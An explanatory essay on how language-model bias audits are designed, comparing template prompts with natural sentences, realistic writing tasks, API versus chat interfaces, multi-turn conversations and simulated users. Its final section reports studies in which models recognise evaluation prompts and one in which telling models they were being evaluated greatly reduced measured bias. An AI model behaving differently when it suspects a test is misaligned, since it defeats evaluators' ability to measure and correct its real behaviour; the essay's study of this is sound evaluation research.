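One way to test whether templates exaggerate bias is to compare them with sentences that people wrote for other reasons. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun, 2022) shortens Wikipedia descriptions of occupations into prompts, such as "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where", and compares them with 17 templates, such as "The [occupation] said that". The Wikipedia prompts averaged 16 words, compared with four for the templates.

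They then measured the difference between GPT-2's probabilities of continuing with "he" and with "she". Across four sizes of the model, the average difference was 0.14 to 0.18 for the templates and 0.04 to 0.06 for the Wikipedia prompts, so the templates made GPT-2 look roughly three to five times as biased.

When Alnegheimish and colleagues replaced the occupation in the templates with "person", more than half of the gap remained in every model, so much of it had nothing to do with occupations. An auditor who used only the original templates would have attributed GPT-2's general preference for "he" to job stereotypes. The same check is less informative for the Wikipedia prompts, because a phrase like "crafts objects from silver" still indicates the occupation.

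The comparison also depends on how the researchers measured the gap. These are some of their results for individual templates:

| Template | P(he) and P(she), difference | P(he) / P(she) |
|---|---|---|
| The [occupation] wanted that | 0.006 | 1.98 |
| The [occupation] desired that | 0.040 | 2.37 |
| The [occupation] yelled that | 0.100 | 2.27 |
| The [occupation] yelled because | 0.136 | 2.18 |

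Alnegheimish and colleagues suggest that "desired" shows more bias than "wanted" because it is a more powerful and masculine word. The difference between the two pronouns' probabilities is nearly seven times as large for "desired", but their ratio is only slightly higher. The difference is probably larger mainly because GPT-2 seldom continues "wanted that" with either pronoun, so the difference for "wanted" can only be small. With "yelled", changing "that" to "because" increases the difference but slightly reduces the ratio.

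The same effect could explain part of the gap between the templates and the Wikipedia prompts. The templates end in "that" or "because", while the first choice for ending a Wikipedia prompt was "where", which may make a pronoun less likely to come next. The paper gives no ratios for the Wikipedia prompts, so readers can't check this. Alnegheimish and colleagues warn against calling either method more accurate, and encyclopedia entries aren't much like the messages people send to chatbots.

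### Realistic tasks

Lum and colleagues checked whether standard bias tests predict which model will be least biased in realistic writing. In one standard test, the model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to in a sentence about two workers. In another, which was close to a search template, the model continued "[occupation] is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male words such as "he" and female words such as "she".

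For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English. Lum and colleagues used 40 occupations, half with mostly male and half with mostly female workers. They collected 30 texts per task and occupation from each of three Llama-2 models and 64 from each of four Flan-PaLM models. They classed each text as male or female by its pronouns and calculated three scores:

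- skew = average of (share male − share female)
- neutrality = average of |share male − share female|
- stereotype = average of (share that fits the stereotype − share that goes against it)

An invented example with two occupations shows how the scores differ:

| Stories | Skew | Neutrality | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers always male, nurses always female | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineers and nurses always male | 1 | 1 | 0 |
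| Each half male and half female | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the three Llama-2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on the standard tests by all three scores. Across three realistic tasks, each measured with the same three scores, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while a model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. Results were also inconsistent across the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories didn't predict a good result for English lessons.

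This is a reason not to choose a model by its score on a standard test, but it doesn't prove that the two kinds of test are unrelated. A standard test that identified the right model half the time would be right in two or fewer of nine comparisons about 9% of the time, even if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because the three scores come from the same texts. Each realistic task also used only one prompt, so some of the disagreement between tasks could come from wording. Lum and colleagues acknowledge they didn't base their prompts on a systematic review of how people phrase such requests.

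### Chat products and longer conversations

Chatbots, like search engines, can respond differently through an API than through the page most users see. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

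On the bias benchmark BBQ, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than its GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower through the chat interface (90.8% against 93.9%). With 200 questions, those differences amount to about three and six questions, so the reversal is modest evidence about these two models. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions hardly reduced the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm that the API and the chat interface used exactly the same model.

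Conversations also last longer than one query. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) reports a bias score for Gemini 2.5 Flash of 1.67% on single questions and 26.67% after five turns of one type of test dialogue. Some rise is expected because the score accumulates over the conversation, but if each turn had an independent 1.67% chance of bias, the score after five turns would be only about 8% (1 − 0.9833⁵).

Template queries that name a group may overstate bias in conversations that only imply the group. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), bias scores fell by about 40% on average when questions hinted at the group instead of naming it. A single template query could also understate bias in long conversations.

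*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures behaviour during a conversation. Two copies of a model discuss a test question, and one copy has an identity such as "a Black physician". When they disagree, the researchers record how often each copy adopts the other's answer and whether that depends on the identity. Across 8 million conversations, they found patterns specific to each model that held across benchmarks, whereas ordinary test scores changed with the answer format. These conversations are still far from ordinary use because they consist of two copies of a model debating a test question.

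Asking a model to write realistic prompts only partly solves the problem. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) hid the last user message in WildChat conversations and had GPT-5 write a likely replacement. A model acting as judge then scored how closely the messages resembled a user's style. The real messages scored 4.07 out of 5 and the replacements 2.94.

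No published study appears to have compared template scores with stereotypes in users' own conversations. A researcher could take real messages that mention older women, write versions about older men where that makes sense, and send both to a current model. Comparing the difference between the model's responses with the difference found using templates would show whether the two methods agree on direction and size.

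### Prompts that look like tests

A chat model may also behave differently because a bare template looks like a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models distinguished benchmark transcripts from real use with scores above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies. In one, only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests in the two settings. In the other, models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same.

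*Value Leakage* (2026) added a note telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced bias, which in that study meant the influence of a model's own values on its answers, not stereotypes about groups. The paper argues that the models were unlikely to have suspected a test without the note, because the note would then have had no effect. The result rules out models that were already certain they were being tested, but a model that only half suspected a test could still react to the note.

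If stereotypes respond in the same way, a template that looks like a test will make a model seem less biased than it is in ordinary use. Critics of "trick tests" expect the opposite, that such templates exaggerate bias. An auditor can test for this effect by putting the same question inside an ordinary request, such as one for help with a talk about ageing, and checking whether the gap between older women and older men grows.
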